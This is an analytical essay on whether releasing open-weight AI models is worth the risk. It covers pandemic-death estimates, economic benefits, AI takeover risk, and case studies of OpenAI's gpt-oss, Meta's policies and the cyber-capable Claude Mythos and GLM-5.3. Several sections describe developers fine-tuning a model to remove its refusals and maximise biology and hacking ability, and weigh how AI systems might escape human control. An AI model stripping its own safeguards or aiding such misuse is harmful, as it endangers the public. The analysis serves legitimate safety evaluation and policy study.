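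The inputs he gives do not quite produce his total. He says COVID-19 killed about 30 million people, and that publication would raise the yearly chance of such a pandemic by "somewhat more than 0.1%". But:

0.1% × 30 million deaths = 30,000 deaths a year

If the average pandemic killed 30 million people, the added chance would have to be about 0.33%, or 1 in 300, to give 100,000 expected deaths. An added chance of 0.1% would be enough if the average were 100 million, for example if nine in ten pandemics killed 30 million people and the tenth killed 730 million. Greenblatt mentions that some pandemics are far deadlier than others and that one attack might inspire more, so he may have had something like this in mind.

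The number of deaths that open release adds also depends on how many would occur without it. By Greenblatt's own account, companies were then offering several models that might have been dangerous enough, including OpenAI's o3, without such safeguards. If poorly guarded closed models would cause 40,000 of the 100,000 deaths anyway, open release adds only 60,000. The estimate also covers open release of this whole class of models, so a developer cannot attribute all the deaths to one model if others like it are already public.

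### The value of a statistical life

Greenblatt valued each death at $1 million to $10 million, including the wider economic damage from a pandemic. This gives a yearly cost of $100 billion to $1 trillion.

Economists call a price of this kind the value of a statistical life. Suppose 100,000 people would each pay $142 to remove a 1-in-100,000 risk of dying this year. Together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one death on average, so the value of a statistical life would be $14.2 million. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) gives this figure for 2025. It is the sum of what people would pay for small reductions in risk, not the worth of any particular person's life.

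At $14.2 million each, 100,000 deaths would cost $1.42 trillion, more than the top of Greenblatt's range. But most victims of a pandemic would live outside the United States, and people with lower incomes can spend less on safety, so an analyst who used local values would count a death in a poor country for less. Many people find that unacceptable, and choosing one value for everyone is a moral decision that can't be settled with market data. The $14.2 million figure is also based on small, separate risks, and what people would pay to avoid a 1-in-100,000 risk is a poor guide to what a society should pay to avoid losing 30 million people at once.

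The table varies the inputs. Its last column divides the cost by $100 trillion, the size of the world economy that Greenblatt's percentages imply.

| Added chance per year | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths per year | Cost at $1 million to $10 million per death | Gain in world output needed to match it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03% | 10 million | 3,000 | $3 billion to $30 billion | 0.003% to 0.03% |
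| 0.1% | 30 million | 30,000 | $30 billion to $300 billion | 0.03% to 0.3% |
| 0.33% | 30 million | 100,000 | $100 billion to $1 trillion | 0.1% to 1% |
| 0.1% | 100 million | 100,000 | $100 billion to $1 trillion | 0.1% to 1% |
| 1% | 30 million | 300,000 | $300 billion to $3 trillion | 0.3% to 3% |

The highest cost is a thousand times the lowest. The dollar value placed on a death accounts for a factor of 10, and the chance and size of a pandemic together account for the remaining factor of 100. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) multiplies the same kinds of quantity (attacks per year, the chance that one succeeds, and deaths per success) and also uses the value of a statistical life to convert deaths into dollars. For biology, though, it gives no figures for attacks per year or deaths per success.

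Costs and benefits can also arrive at different times, and economists usually discount future amounts, which means counting them for less than present ones. *Accounting Methods under EO 14192*, guidance from OIRA, the US office that reviews regulations, uses a discount rate of 7% a year, so a $200 million cost counts as $187 million if it comes a year later. Guidance from 2023 had lowered the default rate from 3% to 2%, according to the law firm Bergeson & Campbell. *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* notes that the government withdrew the 2023 guidance in February 2025.

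The discount rate affects the comparison because a release's harms can last longer than its benefits. A model is most useful before better ones replace it, while attackers can keep the weights for as long as the weights remain dangerous. The present value of a constant yearly harm that never ends is the yearly amount divided by the discount rate. For $100 billion a year, that is $5 trillion at 2% and about $1.4 trillion at 7%.

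### Averages that depend on rare disasters

If a release adds a 1-in-300 chance each year of a pandemic that kills 30 million people, the average is 100,000 added deaths a year, but most years would have none. There is a 97% chance that ten years pass without such a pandemic, so a decade without one would be weak evidence that the estimate was too high. Using the average also means treating a 1-in-300 chance of 30 million deaths as exactly as bad as 100,000 certain deaths, which people with a low risk tolerance would reject.

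Experience can't settle the matter soon, so the best check is to compare estimates made in different ways. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, considered only epidemics started by individuals or very small groups. He estimated how many people have relevant training, what share of them want to try, could succeed and could evade detection, how often an attack would start an epidemic, and how many people would die. He then supposed that AI gave another tenth of science graduates the necessary laboratory skill and also helped them plan.

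The yearly chance of such an epidemic rose from 0.15% to about 1%, and expected deaths rose from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. Righetti valued the extra 12,000 deaths at $8.75 million each, or about $100 billion a year. In a worse scenario, in which AI also helped attackers find more dangerous viruses, the estimate was 50,000 extra deaths, valued at about $440 billion. Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong records reviewed the work. Their median estimate for the first scenario was 8,000 deaths a year instead of 14,000.

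Righetti's 12,000 and Greenblatt's 100,000 are different kinds of average, so they can't be compared directly. Righetti's estimate of 14,000 deaths a year with AI help is a median, from a range of 1,200 to 305,000. An expected value needs the mean, which the worst possibilities pull upwards. If the logarithms of Righetti's results follow a bell curve, the mean is about four times the median. That gives roughly 58,000 deaths a year with AI help and 8,000 without it. The difference of 50,000 is half of Greenblatt's figure, which is close agreement for estimates this uncertain.

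However, Righetti compared AI help without safeguards to no AI help, while Greenblatt compared open models to well-guarded closed ones. These comparisons match only if the safeguards on closed models stop nearly all the harm.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports 46 biology and biosecurity experts' median forecasts for a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. They forecast a baseline yearly risk of 0.3%, rising to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to do the key laboratory work. With the same AI capability, the risk fell to 0.4% if the most advanced models had to be closed and well guarded and DNA suppliers had to screen their customers and orders. The two measures together therefore cut the forecast risk by 0.85 percentage points, which would save Greenblatt's 100,000 lives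 a year if the average epidemic killed about 12 million people. But screening DNA orders also hinders people who use open models, so closed weights account for only part of the reduction.

More recent evidence suggests that the models of mid-2025 were less helpful than experts had feared. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) describes an eight-week trial of 153 novices by the non-profit Active Site. Of the novices who could use AI models, including some with their biosecurity safeguards removed, 5.2% completed three core laboratory tasks, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet. Forecasters had expected 27% of the AI group to succeed. After seeing the results, they lowered their median estimate of the yearly risk of a major human-caused outbreak from 0.3% to 0.2%. They would raise it to 0.7% if a later trial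 found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed.

The trial is consistent with Greenblatt's estimate, which applies only to models that significantly help amateurs. It suggests that models had not reached that level by mid-2025. It is weak evidence against a moderate effect, because only about nine people across the two groups completed all three tasks, and newer models are more capable.

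### Break-even analysis

Greenblatt estimated that for the economic benefits of open release to match the harm, it would have to raise GDP by 0.1% to 1% more than the same models would if they stayed closed. He doubted that it would, but he did not estimate the benefits themselves.

This is a break-even analysis, like Gryphon's threshold for malicious acts. According to the National Academies' *Reducing the Threat of Improvised Explosive Device Attacks* (2018), US government guidance recommends the method when an agency can't put a money value on an important effect. RAND's *Using Probabilistic Terrorism Risk Modeling For Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis* applied it to a rule on travel documents at US land borders, because nobody could estimate the reduction in terrorism well enough for an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits.

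Break-even analysis is most useful when the threshold is far above or below any plausible value. In *Breaking Bad?*, the legal scholar Farber (2014) argues that it can mislead in harder cases. People who can't estimate a risk may be no better at saying which values are plausible. They may also ask only whether the harm will probably exceed the threshold. Suppose a release brings $50 billion in benefits, with a 90% chance of $10 billion in harm and a 10% chance of $1 trillion. The harm will probably be smaller than the benefits, but the average harm is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 1,000 = $109 billion, more than twice the benefits. Farber adds that officials who have approved similar projects for years without a disaster tend to dismiss the risk of one.

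### What open models save their users

To see whether open models come near the threshold, an assessor needs an estimate of their economic value. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) provides the best-known one, using data from OpenRouter, a service that lets customers send requests to hundreds of open and closed models and handles just under 1% of the market. Between May and September 2025, open models processed about 20% of the tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write) but accounted for only about 4% of the revenue. They cost $0.23 per million tokens on average, while closed models cost $1.86.

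Part of the difference comes from competition. Only the developer and its partners can sell access to a closed model, but any company with enough chips can sell access to an open one. Sixteen companies were offering the open model DeepSeek-V3. Quality explains less of the difference, since open models scored about 90% as high as closed ones on a test of graduate-level science.

Nagle and Yue then looked for closed models that had a cheaper open rival with a better test score. They calculated that total spending would have fallen by about 70% if customers had switched to those rivals. Applied to a world market of $35.1 billion in 2025, this is a saving of $24.8 billion a year. Under other assumptions, the savings range from $20.1 billion to $48.3 billion.

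Customers could have made these savings but did not. Some of them had good reasons to stay with closed models. Test scores may not measure reliability or style, and a large supplier can be held responsible if things go wrong. Eastwood also points out in *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?* that the $24.8 billion does not account for the cost of changing models. Customers could have made some of the savings by switching to a cheaper closed model.

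Nagle and Yue reversed the calculation to estimate the savings customers actually made. They estimated that users of open models would have paid $350 million to $1.23 billion more a year if they had moved to the cheapest closed model that was at least as good. This is much closer to the comparison Greenblatt needs, because his baseline also replaces open models with closed ones. The higher figure is about one-eightieth of the bottom of his $100 billion to $1 trillion range. If customers made all the possible savings, the total would still be only a quarter of that minimum.

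The lower estimate excludes models that people run on their own machines, fine-tuned models, and whatever other developers learn from published weights. It also assumes that closed models would cost the same without open competition. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) argues that a credible open alternative limits what closed providers can charge even if nobody switches to it. But for this effect alone to be worth $100 billion in a $35.1 billion market, customers would have to buy the same amount at nearly four times the price without open models. *State of AI* (2026), another study of OpenRouter, gives some support for the idea that they would keep buying, since a model that costs 10% less has only 0.5% to 0.7% more use. But that compares different models and does not show how customers would respond to one large price rise.

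Part of any saving to customers is also lost profit for suppliers, so the gain to society as a whole is smaller.

Open models have become more popular since the study. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, reports that their use rose sharply in the eighteen months after DeepSeek R1's release in January 2025, though use of closed models grew too. Tunguz (2026), a venture investor, reports in *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models* that open models accounted for 69.1% of one week's OpenRouter tokens that could be assigned to a named model. Mozilla estimated that open models accounted for about a third of real-world use but only 4% of revenue. More use would raise the actual savings, but even a tenfold increase would leave them below $13 billion a year.

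Broader estimates come closer to Greenblatt's threshold but use the wrong baseline. Nagle and Yue cite a 2025 estimate that chatbots are worth $97 billion to their users beyond what they pay, but most of that value would remain if the models were closed. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) cites a forecast that open-source software will eventually contribute about 2.2% of GDP and suggests that open models may have similar effects, though it acknowledges that there is little direct evidence. Even if they did, the 2.2% would be the value of all open models, including the many too weak to help anyone make a weapon. Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, estimate that developers' short-term benefits from openness cover less than half of its immediate costs to them. That helps explain why companies publish or withhold models, but it does not measure the benefit to everyone else.

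On the economic evidence, Greenblatt's doubts are reasonable if his estimate of the deaths is roughly right. At $1 million per death, 3,000 expected deaths a year would be offset by only $3 billion in annual benefits, and actual savings together with lower closed-model prices could plausibly exceed that. Some benefits, such as better medical research, would also save lives without adding much to GDP, so an assessor should give those lives the same dollar value as the lives lost.

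### The effect on the risk of AI takeover

Greenblatt's case for tolerating release depends on its effect on later risks. He put the chance that AI systems will escape human control and take power at roughly 30%. He expected such a takeover and other causes to kill perhaps 20% of humanity, as a probability-weighted average. He thought open weights would reduce this risk by giving safety researchers outside the large companies full access to capable models. He also thought open models would make the public more aware of what AI can do, which would also help against other dangers, such as a coup carried out with AI.

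With a world population of 8.23 billion, the reduction needed to offset one year's deaths is small:

Expected deaths from later risks = 20% × 8.23 billion ≈ 1.65 billion

Relative reduction needed = 100,000 ÷ 1.65 billion ≈ 1 in 16,000

The expected share of humanity killed would have to fall from 20% to about 19.9988%. The answer depends heavily on the 20% figure and on how many years the extra deaths continue.

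| Expected share of humanity killed | Reduction needed to offset one year of deaths | Reduction needed to offset ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 in 16,000 | 1 in 1,600 |
| 1% | 1 in 820 | 1 in 82 |
| 0.1% | 1 in 82 | 1 in 8 |

Discounting also increases the reduction needed. If the lives saved come ten years after the lives lost, an annual rate of 7% roughly doubles it. Many philosophers reject discounting lives merely because they come later.

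A very small threshold is not in itself a reason to distrust the argument, since a small effect is easier to achieve than a large one. Suppose, as seems reasonable, that safety research outside the companies will reduce the later risk by 1%, and that open weights make that research 1% more effective. The extra reduction is about 1 in 10,000, which is enough to offset one year's deaths.

Equally modest assumptions support the opposite conclusion. Open weights also help outsiders make AI more capable in general, which Greenblatt thought was probably bad on balance. If this raised the later risk by 1 in 10,000, it would cancel the benefit from safety research, and nothing would offset the pandemic deaths. The decision depends on which of two tiny effects is larger, and nobody can measure either. Later events won't settle the question, because nobody could tell from a takeover, or from its absence,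 what effect a change of 1 in 16,000 had. The estimate of pandemic deaths is also very uncertain, but trials and better data can improve it.

Greenblatt acknowledged that open weights would matter much less if companies gave safety researchers deeper access to closed models. Suppose such access provided nine-tenths of the reduction in risk. Only the remaining tenth would then count in favor of open release, so to offset the same 100,000 deaths, the total reduction would have to be ten times as large, or 1 in 1,600.

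An amount this small and uncertain can't justify a company's decision to publish, and Greenblatt did not use it that way. He called release a large "tax in blood" for an uncertain gain and declined to campaign for it. He thought a company that published such a model would be acting aggressively, unless an impartial and legitimate body, such as a citizens' assembly, had made the decision. He advised people mainly worried about takeover not to campaign against release either, partly because open models are popular and a fight over them would use up political influence. The calculation better supports that advice, which requires only that the balance be unclear. But it will persuade only people who share his view of the later risks. Greenblatt said that if he expected governments and companies to handle those risks well, the deaths would probably not be worth accepting.

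### Precautions, and the point at which he would oppose release

Some precautions change the balance, though they don't settle the question of takeover. Greenblatt guessed that removing dangerous virology from the training data might reduce the risk from an open model by a factor of two or three, although attackers could try to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning. A threefold reduction would cut his estimate to about 33,000 deaths a year and the cost to between $33 billion and $330 billion. He thought that much better screening of DNA orders could remove most of the risk at this level of capability. He wanted developers, whatever their view of the wider argument, to filter their training data, argue publicly for better DNA screening and test their models properly before release.

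He expected open release to become harmful on balance once models could greatly speed up AI research, perhaps making algorithmic progress 1.5 times as fast, or could keep themselves running, copy themselves and adapt without human help. Open release would then probably increase the risk of takeover, adding to the harm from the deaths instead of offsetting it. He was less certain about models that could speed up the development of new biological weapons, but thought releasing those models openly would probably be bad too. He also opposed any release that would reveal major advances in training methods to rival developers who did not already know them.

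Greenblatt doubted that large companies or governments would want to publish models this capable, so he saw little need to campaign against doing so. He thought the main exception would be a developer that underestimated what its model could do.

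## OpenAI's gpt-oss: how developers justify a release

Greenblatt wanted developers to test their models properly before publishing them. In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b, its first open language models since GPT-2. Before the release, it put the larger model through an unusually demanding test. Its researchers trained a copy to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, then compared it with models people could already use. OpenAI had no similar study of the benefits.

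### Two questions about risk

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that, before release, the company investigated whether an attacker could fine-tune gpt-oss-120b to reach "High" capability in biology and chemistry, or in hacking. It also investigated whether the release would significantly advance what open models can do in biology.

"High" is a level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks. In biology, a model reaches it by giving novices meaningful help, beyond what they already have, in making a known biological threat. The first question is therefore about an absolute limit, and the second is about marginal risk relative to existing open models.

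In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe how OpenAI tried to answer both. They note that developers of recent open models had estimated possible harm from how often the released version refused dangerous requests. The refusal rate is a poor guide to what an attacker can do after removing the refusals.

OpenAI's researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it almost never refused but was otherwise about as capable as before. They then trained one copy further on biology and web searches, and another on hacking exercises. They assumed an attacker who had technical skill, good training tools and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who could not build such a model from scratch.

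Few attackers have those resources, so the test was harsh in that respect, but it did not establish the worst case. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they used a fairly small training dataset and simple software tools, and that someone else might get more capability out of the model.

### The biology scores

The table gives percentage scores on three of the biology tests. "Hostile training" is the full treatment described above. The researchers had also removed refusals from o3, which was then one of OpenAI's strongest closed models.

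| Test | gpt-oss as released | gpt-oss after hostile training | Best other open model | o3 | Expert baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long questions about making a biological threat | 0 | 71.5 | 76.8 (Qwen3 Thinking) | 72.0 | about 20 |
| Finding errors in published lab procedures | 26.5 | 28.2 | 23.8 (DeepSeek R1) | 39.2 | 54 |
| Finding errors in unpublished lab procedures | 23.0 | 25.7 | 18.4 (DeepSeek R1) | 32.2 | 36.4 |

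The released model scored 0 on the first test because it refused to answer. Hostile training raised that score substantially but added only two or three points on the lab procedures. A fourth test used multiple-choice questions about practical knowledge that scientists seldom write down. The retrained model scored 75.7, Kimi K2 (an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot) scored 74.6, and o3 was within about a point.

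OpenAI answered its first question by comparing the retrained gpt-oss with o3, which it had already judged to be below High. The retrained model was roughly level with o3 on two tests and clearly worse on the other two. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss was also below High.

If OpenAI was wrong about o3, it may also be wrong about gpt-oss. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News* reports that Greenblatt saw about a 25% chance that people would later decide gpt-oss-120b had met the High standard. Greenblatt still thought the release made people safer on balance. The tests also mostly use harmless stand-ins for the difficult steps in making a weapon, and answering questions about a lab procedure differs from carrying it out. But AI gave novices little help in Active Site's laboratory trial, which supports OpenAI's conclusion for models of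 that period.

### How much gpt-oss added to existing open models

The answer to the second question varies by test. Other open models already matched gpt-oss on questions about making a biological threat. On unpublished lab procedures, the retrained gpt-oss scored 7.3 points, or about 40%, higher than the best of them, and even the released version was ahead by a statistically significant margin. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability but would not substantially advance the frontier. They did not say how large an advance would count as substantial. Mowshowitz thought the jump on one of OpenAI's charts looked potentially substantial.

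The comparison probably exaggerates what gpt-oss added. OpenAI did not give the other open models hostile training, and in most tests they could not search the web. In separate tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, the retrained gpt-oss scored about 3 to 5 points higher on average than a version of DeepSeek R1 with web search. An attacker who spent millions of dollars on R1 might have narrowed the gap further.

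The baseline also changed during the study. OpenAI began by comparing gpt-oss mainly with R1, then added Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 when their developers released them. On the multiple-choice test, the retrained model led R1, which scored 68.7, by 7 points, but it led Kimi K2 by about 1. R1 remained the best other open model on both tests of lab procedures, so adding the new models did not change the comparison there.

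OpenAI later weakened its claim. According to Mowshowitz, it originally wrote that on most tests existing open models came close to gpt-oss *after* hostile training. The current model card says only that on most tests some other open model scores at or near gpt-oss-120b. The scores above fit the current claim better, since other open models clearly matched the retrained version on two of the four tests, and equalled or came within three points of the released version on three. But an attacker would use the retrained version, so the current claim is less relevant to the risk.

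The study also tested a precaution that Greenblatt had recommended. OpenAI had filtered hazardous material out of the training data and roughly halved the amount taken from several biology datasets. Yet gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability that OpenAI had trained without the same reduction. This attempt therefore had no obvious effect, though removing dangerous material more thoroughly may still work, as other researchers have found.

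### Hacking

OpenAI trained the hacking copy on 264 exercises in which the model has to break into a program or decode a message to find a hidden piece of text. OpenAI reports that the copy scored 3 percentage points below o3 on professional-level exercises it had not been trained on. The researchers also ran five simulated attacks on computer networks, and neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed any of them without help.

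Repeated attempts can make up for some lack of skill. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would solve 75% of the professional exercises with 367 attempts at each. That many attempts might be practical for someone searching public code for flaws on their own machines, but hundreds of failures on a live system would probably attract attention.

Hostile training made little difference to hacking because the released model never refused these tasks, and web search seldom helped. The retrained copy mostly failed for general reasons, such as misjudging time limits or giving up on a promising approach too early. Developers of all kinds of AI agents work on those weaknesses, so the result is a poor guide to later open models, which could become better at hacking without anyone training them to hack.

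### METR's review

OpenAI asked outside experts to check its method: SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang, and METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. According to the model card, the experts made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 they considered most urgent.

METR made 17 of the 22 recommendations, six of them urgent. It asked OpenAI to train the model on data closer to the test of published lab procedures, check that test for errors, and report how much refusals contributed to low scores. METR focused on that test because o3 had already beaten the expert baseline on the other three biology tests OpenAI was then using. OpenAI found that an earlier version of the test had overestimated performance, and reran all the models on a corrected version. OpenAI counted nine of METR's recommendations as adopted, but METR's table adds up to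 eight.

METR also asked what scores would classify a model as High. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, but did not disclose them or the reasons for them. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how close gpt-oss came to the thresholds, or check that OpenAI kept to them. Similarly, OpenAI never said how much misuse of GPT-2 would stop the next stage of its release.

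The review was narrow by design. OpenAI accepted only recommendations it could carry out in 14 business days, and METR did not assess the model as a whole or whether its weights should be released. Under a non-disclosure agreement, METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account. METR says the approval requirement did not change its conclusions, though it removed a reference to an unpublished draft at OpenAI's request. Readers can reasonably treat the review as evidence that the risk tests improved, but not as an outside endorsement of the release.

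### The case for the benefits

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was much more confident about the balance of benefits and harms than the risk study could justify. "We believe far more good than bad will come from it," he wrote when announcing the models, quoted in Sherwood News' *OpenAI releases open-weight gpt-oss models to compete with DeepSeek, Meta*. He expected faster innovation, new kinds of research and products, more privacy, and more control for people over their AI. OpenAI's *Open weights and AI for all* adds that open models lower barriers for emerging markets and small organisations. It compares them to Linux, the free operating system that many developers improve for one another.

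All of this is plausible, but OpenAI did not estimate how many people would benefit, by how much, or what they would have used instead. Altman's one specific example was that gpt-oss-120b does about as well as o3 on difficult health questions, which doesn't show how much its release adds. Someone who could already use o3 gains little from a similarly good model. The release mainly helps people and organizations that cannot use a hosted model, such as a hospital that must keep its records on its own machines.

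OpenAI could have applied its second question to benefits too, by asking whether gpt-oss would significantly advance what open models can do in medicine. It could have given Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 the same health questions and reported the difference. If those models did nearly as well as gpt-oss, the marginal benefit in medicine might be as small as the marginal risk in biology.

Such a test would still not measure one of the model's main advantages, its small size. The larger version runs on a single high-end chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, and the smaller one needs as little as 16 gigabytes. Kimi K2 has about a trillion parameters, more than eight times as many as gpt-oss-120b, so far fewer people can run it. A small clinic may therefore gain a lot from gpt-oss even if its answers are no better. But the lower hardware requirements also make the model cheaper to misuse, and Wallace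 and colleagues say they did not account for this in their estimate of marginal risk.

Private use also has a drawback that a full assessment should include. Without web search, gpt-oss-120b answered 78% of the questions wrong on one test of factual knowledge. A hospital that keeps the model offline for privacy would have to supply reliable reference material or check its answers carefully.

Measuring only the risks is defensible when a release adds almost no harm. Even a small benefit then justifies the release, so the developer doesn't need to estimate the benefits precisely. People download gpt-oss-120b millions of times a month, which suggests it has at least some benefit. But if a model adds noticeable risk, the developer needs to know whether the benefits are large enough to justify it, and OpenAI's study provides no way to determine that.

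Altman had also favoured more openness before the study. In January 2025 he said he personally thought OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" on releasing weights, in an online discussion quoted by Willison, a software developer who writes about AI. He added that not everyone at the company agreed. Wallace and colleagues say their results contributed to the decision to publish, and worse results might have prevented it. But low risk is not in itself a reason to publish, and OpenAI had not tested its positive reasons for doing so.

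### Whether a model behind the closed frontier is safe to open

Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's approach as a rule that a developer should not publish a model that reaches High after hostile training, or one that makes the existing situation substantially worse. He thinks this is the right rule for a developer that is going to publish models at all, provided that failing either test would actually have stopped the release.

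Ben Brooks, writing for AI Frontiers in August 2025, says that OpenAI approved gpt-oss partly because it was less capable than the best closed models, including GPT-5, which the company released two days later. He thought developers were converging on a policy of opening models behind the frontier and keeping the best ones closed.

The simpler rule protects much less. Being weaker than o3 was reassuring only because OpenAI thought o3 itself was below the danger level. Once the best closed models are above that level, a model can be weaker than them and still be too dangerous to publish. In July 2025 OpenAI had started treating one of its hosted products, ChatGPT agent, as High in biology. An open model with the same abilities, released a year or two later, would be well behind the best closed models but would help a novice just as much.

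OpenAI removed o3's refusals for the comparison, to represent an attacker who gets around them by rewording requests or splitting a task into harmless-looking parts. This is a sensible way to estimate the most an attacker could get from o3, but most attackers would get less because OpenAI can monitor their requests and close their accounts. An open model that was only as capable as o3 would therefore still add some risk.

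The limit based on other open models lets small increases in risk add up. The retrained gpt-oss raised the best open-model score on unpublished lab procedures from 18.4 to 25.7. If two more releases each raised it by the same 7.3 points, the score would be 40.3, above the expert baseline of 36.4. Each developer could say it had added no more than OpenAI did. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge this problem and say developers should also consider absolute risk.

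Mowshowitz worries about the same process, but he accepts that if other companies will publish their models whatever OpenAI does, holding back gpt-oss would achieve little. His larger objection is that competitors can train their own models on the output of gpt-oss and learn from it how OpenAI trains its models, a harm the model card leaves out. He thought this would help Chinese developers catch up, and called the release a huge mistake even without counting the direct risk of misuse. OpenAI, by contrast, counts the spread of American models among the benefits. An assessor would need to decide whether faster progress by other developers is good or bad before counting it as a benefit or a risk.

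### Brooks's objection and the replies to it

Brooks objects to any policy that keeps open models behind the frontier. He expects advanced AI to become as basic as search engines or cloud computing, and fears that everyone will have to rent it from a few companies. Customers would then lose the usual advantages of open weights for inspection, adaptation and privacy.

He also thinks the policy relies too heavily on one kind of protection, when banks can also block fraudulent payments, software companies can fix security flaws, and firms that sell DNA can refuse suspicious orders. In AI Frontiers, he proposes that governments allow powerful open models by default and restrict one only if there is good evidence of an unacceptable risk that cheaper measures cannot reduce. Before release, governments could require outside tests and a written decision that considers foreseeable risks.

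One reply is that a lag only delays access to a capability. If open models stay a year behind, a hospital that needs today's best model for its records will be able to run an equally good one next year. Patients lose some benefit in the meantime, but the hospital's benefit depends mainly on how good its model is, not on whether better ones exist. A software company using open models will remain a year behind competitors that use the best closed model, so Brooks's objection is stronger for competition than for most private or scientific uses.

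Another reply is that the good evidence of danger Brooks wants before anyone restricts a model may not exist for a frontier model until people have used it. Since nobody can withdraw published weights, this supports delaying a release while testers do useful work, but not a permanent gap, which would continue even if the tests found nothing.

Brooks's own proposals are fairly close to this position. They would have a developer test the model with outside help and publish its reasons, much as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. The remaining disagreement is over what to do when the tests are inconclusive. Brooks would release the model, arguing that in 2025 even the best models gave bad actors only a negligible advantage. That premise needs rechecking for every new generation of models.

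### How Meta has justified its decisions

Meta published its most prominent argument for openness in July 2024, alongside Llama 3.1. In a letter called *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that open models let developers control their own technology, spread power more widely and let more people look for faults. He wrote that anyone assessing harm should first consider whether a model helps people do more damage than they could with information from a search engine.

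That baseline excludes other AI models, which were already available by 2024, so it tends to make a release look more dangerous than it is. But, like Gryphon's test for published information, it can also miss the danger from a model that helps people use facts they could already find. The letter's only figure for benefits was that running Llama 3.1 405B cost about half as much as using a closed model such as GPT-4o. The letter did not name a result that would have stopped the release.

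Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, from February 2025, is more specific about when to stop development. It covers hacking and chemical and biological weapons, and starts from catastrophes that Meta wants to prevent. If a model would uniquely enable someone to cause one, Meta calls the risk critical and stops development. If the model would give significant help but not enough to cause the catastrophe, Meta calls the risk high and keeps the model within a small research group until it has reduced the risk. "Uniquely" and "significant" imply a comparison with what attackers could do without the model, but the framework sets no numerical limits.

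Later in 2025, Meta became more cautious. According to AI Frontiers, it delayed Llama Behemoth, its largest open model, and suggested it might not publish its future "superintelligence" models, citing "novel safety concerns".

| Decision or policy | Baseline for risk | Treatment of benefits | What would stop release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's letter, 2024 | Information from a search engine | Mostly asserted, with one cost comparison | Not stated |
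| Meta's framework, 2025 | What attackers could do without the model | Discussed but not measured | High or critical risk, without numerical limits |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss, 2025 | o3 and existing open models | Asserted | Apparently High capability or a significant advance on open models, with unpublished thresholds |
| Meta's later caution, 2025 | Not stated | Loss from withholding not estimated | Unspecified "novel safety concerns" |

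Meta's caution was no better supported than its earlier enthusiasm, because a company that withholds a model also needs to know what people lose without it. OpenAI's study is the strongest of the four on risk, since it tested the version an attacker would use and published most of the scores. But every stopping condition in the table concerns risk alone. A developer following one could release a model that passed but had almost no marginal benefit, and would have to withhold a very useful one that narrowly failed.

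OpenAI has since used the gpt-oss study to support the release of gpt-oss-safeguard, versions of gpt-oss that sort content according to a policy the user supplies. The *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* says OpenAI trained them without additional biological or hacking data, so the earlier worst-case results still apply. This is a fair use of the marginal approach, because anyone seeking to misuse the new models could already download the old ones. The same argument would not be enough to justify releasing a model with new training in either field, or one that was generally more capable.

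## Claude Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3: the risks of withholding and of releasing

When OpenAI approved gpt-oss in August 2025, the model could not complete any of five simulated network attacks without help. By April 2026 Anthropic had Claude Mythos Preview, which could find unknown flaws in software and build working attacks on them by itself. Anthropic gave it only to defenders it had chosen. In August the Chinese developer Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, a model with similar hacking ability, and published its weights about two weeks later. Both policies carry a security risk. Criminals can use a published model to break into computers, and software makers without access to a withheld model may miss flaws it would have found.

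### The two releases

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but withheld it from commercial release, according to *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (Chmura, 2026). Instead it set up Project Glasswing, a form of structured access that let selected organisations use the model for defence. *Claude Mythos #2* (Mowshowitz) reports that Anthropic committed $100 million in free use and $4 million in donations. By 22 May about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities, which are software flaws an attacker could use, according to *AI now finds software vulnerabilities faster than they get patched*. The aim was to give defenders a head start before attackers had similar models, according to Anthropic's own analysis, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026).

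Z.ai taught GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities by training it on hacking tasks. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that the company considered the model so capable that it delayed releasing the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls. Meanwhile, selected security partners could use the model in controlled environments. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai then published the weights under the MIT licence, which permits almost any use. The company set out a general framework for such decisions only later.

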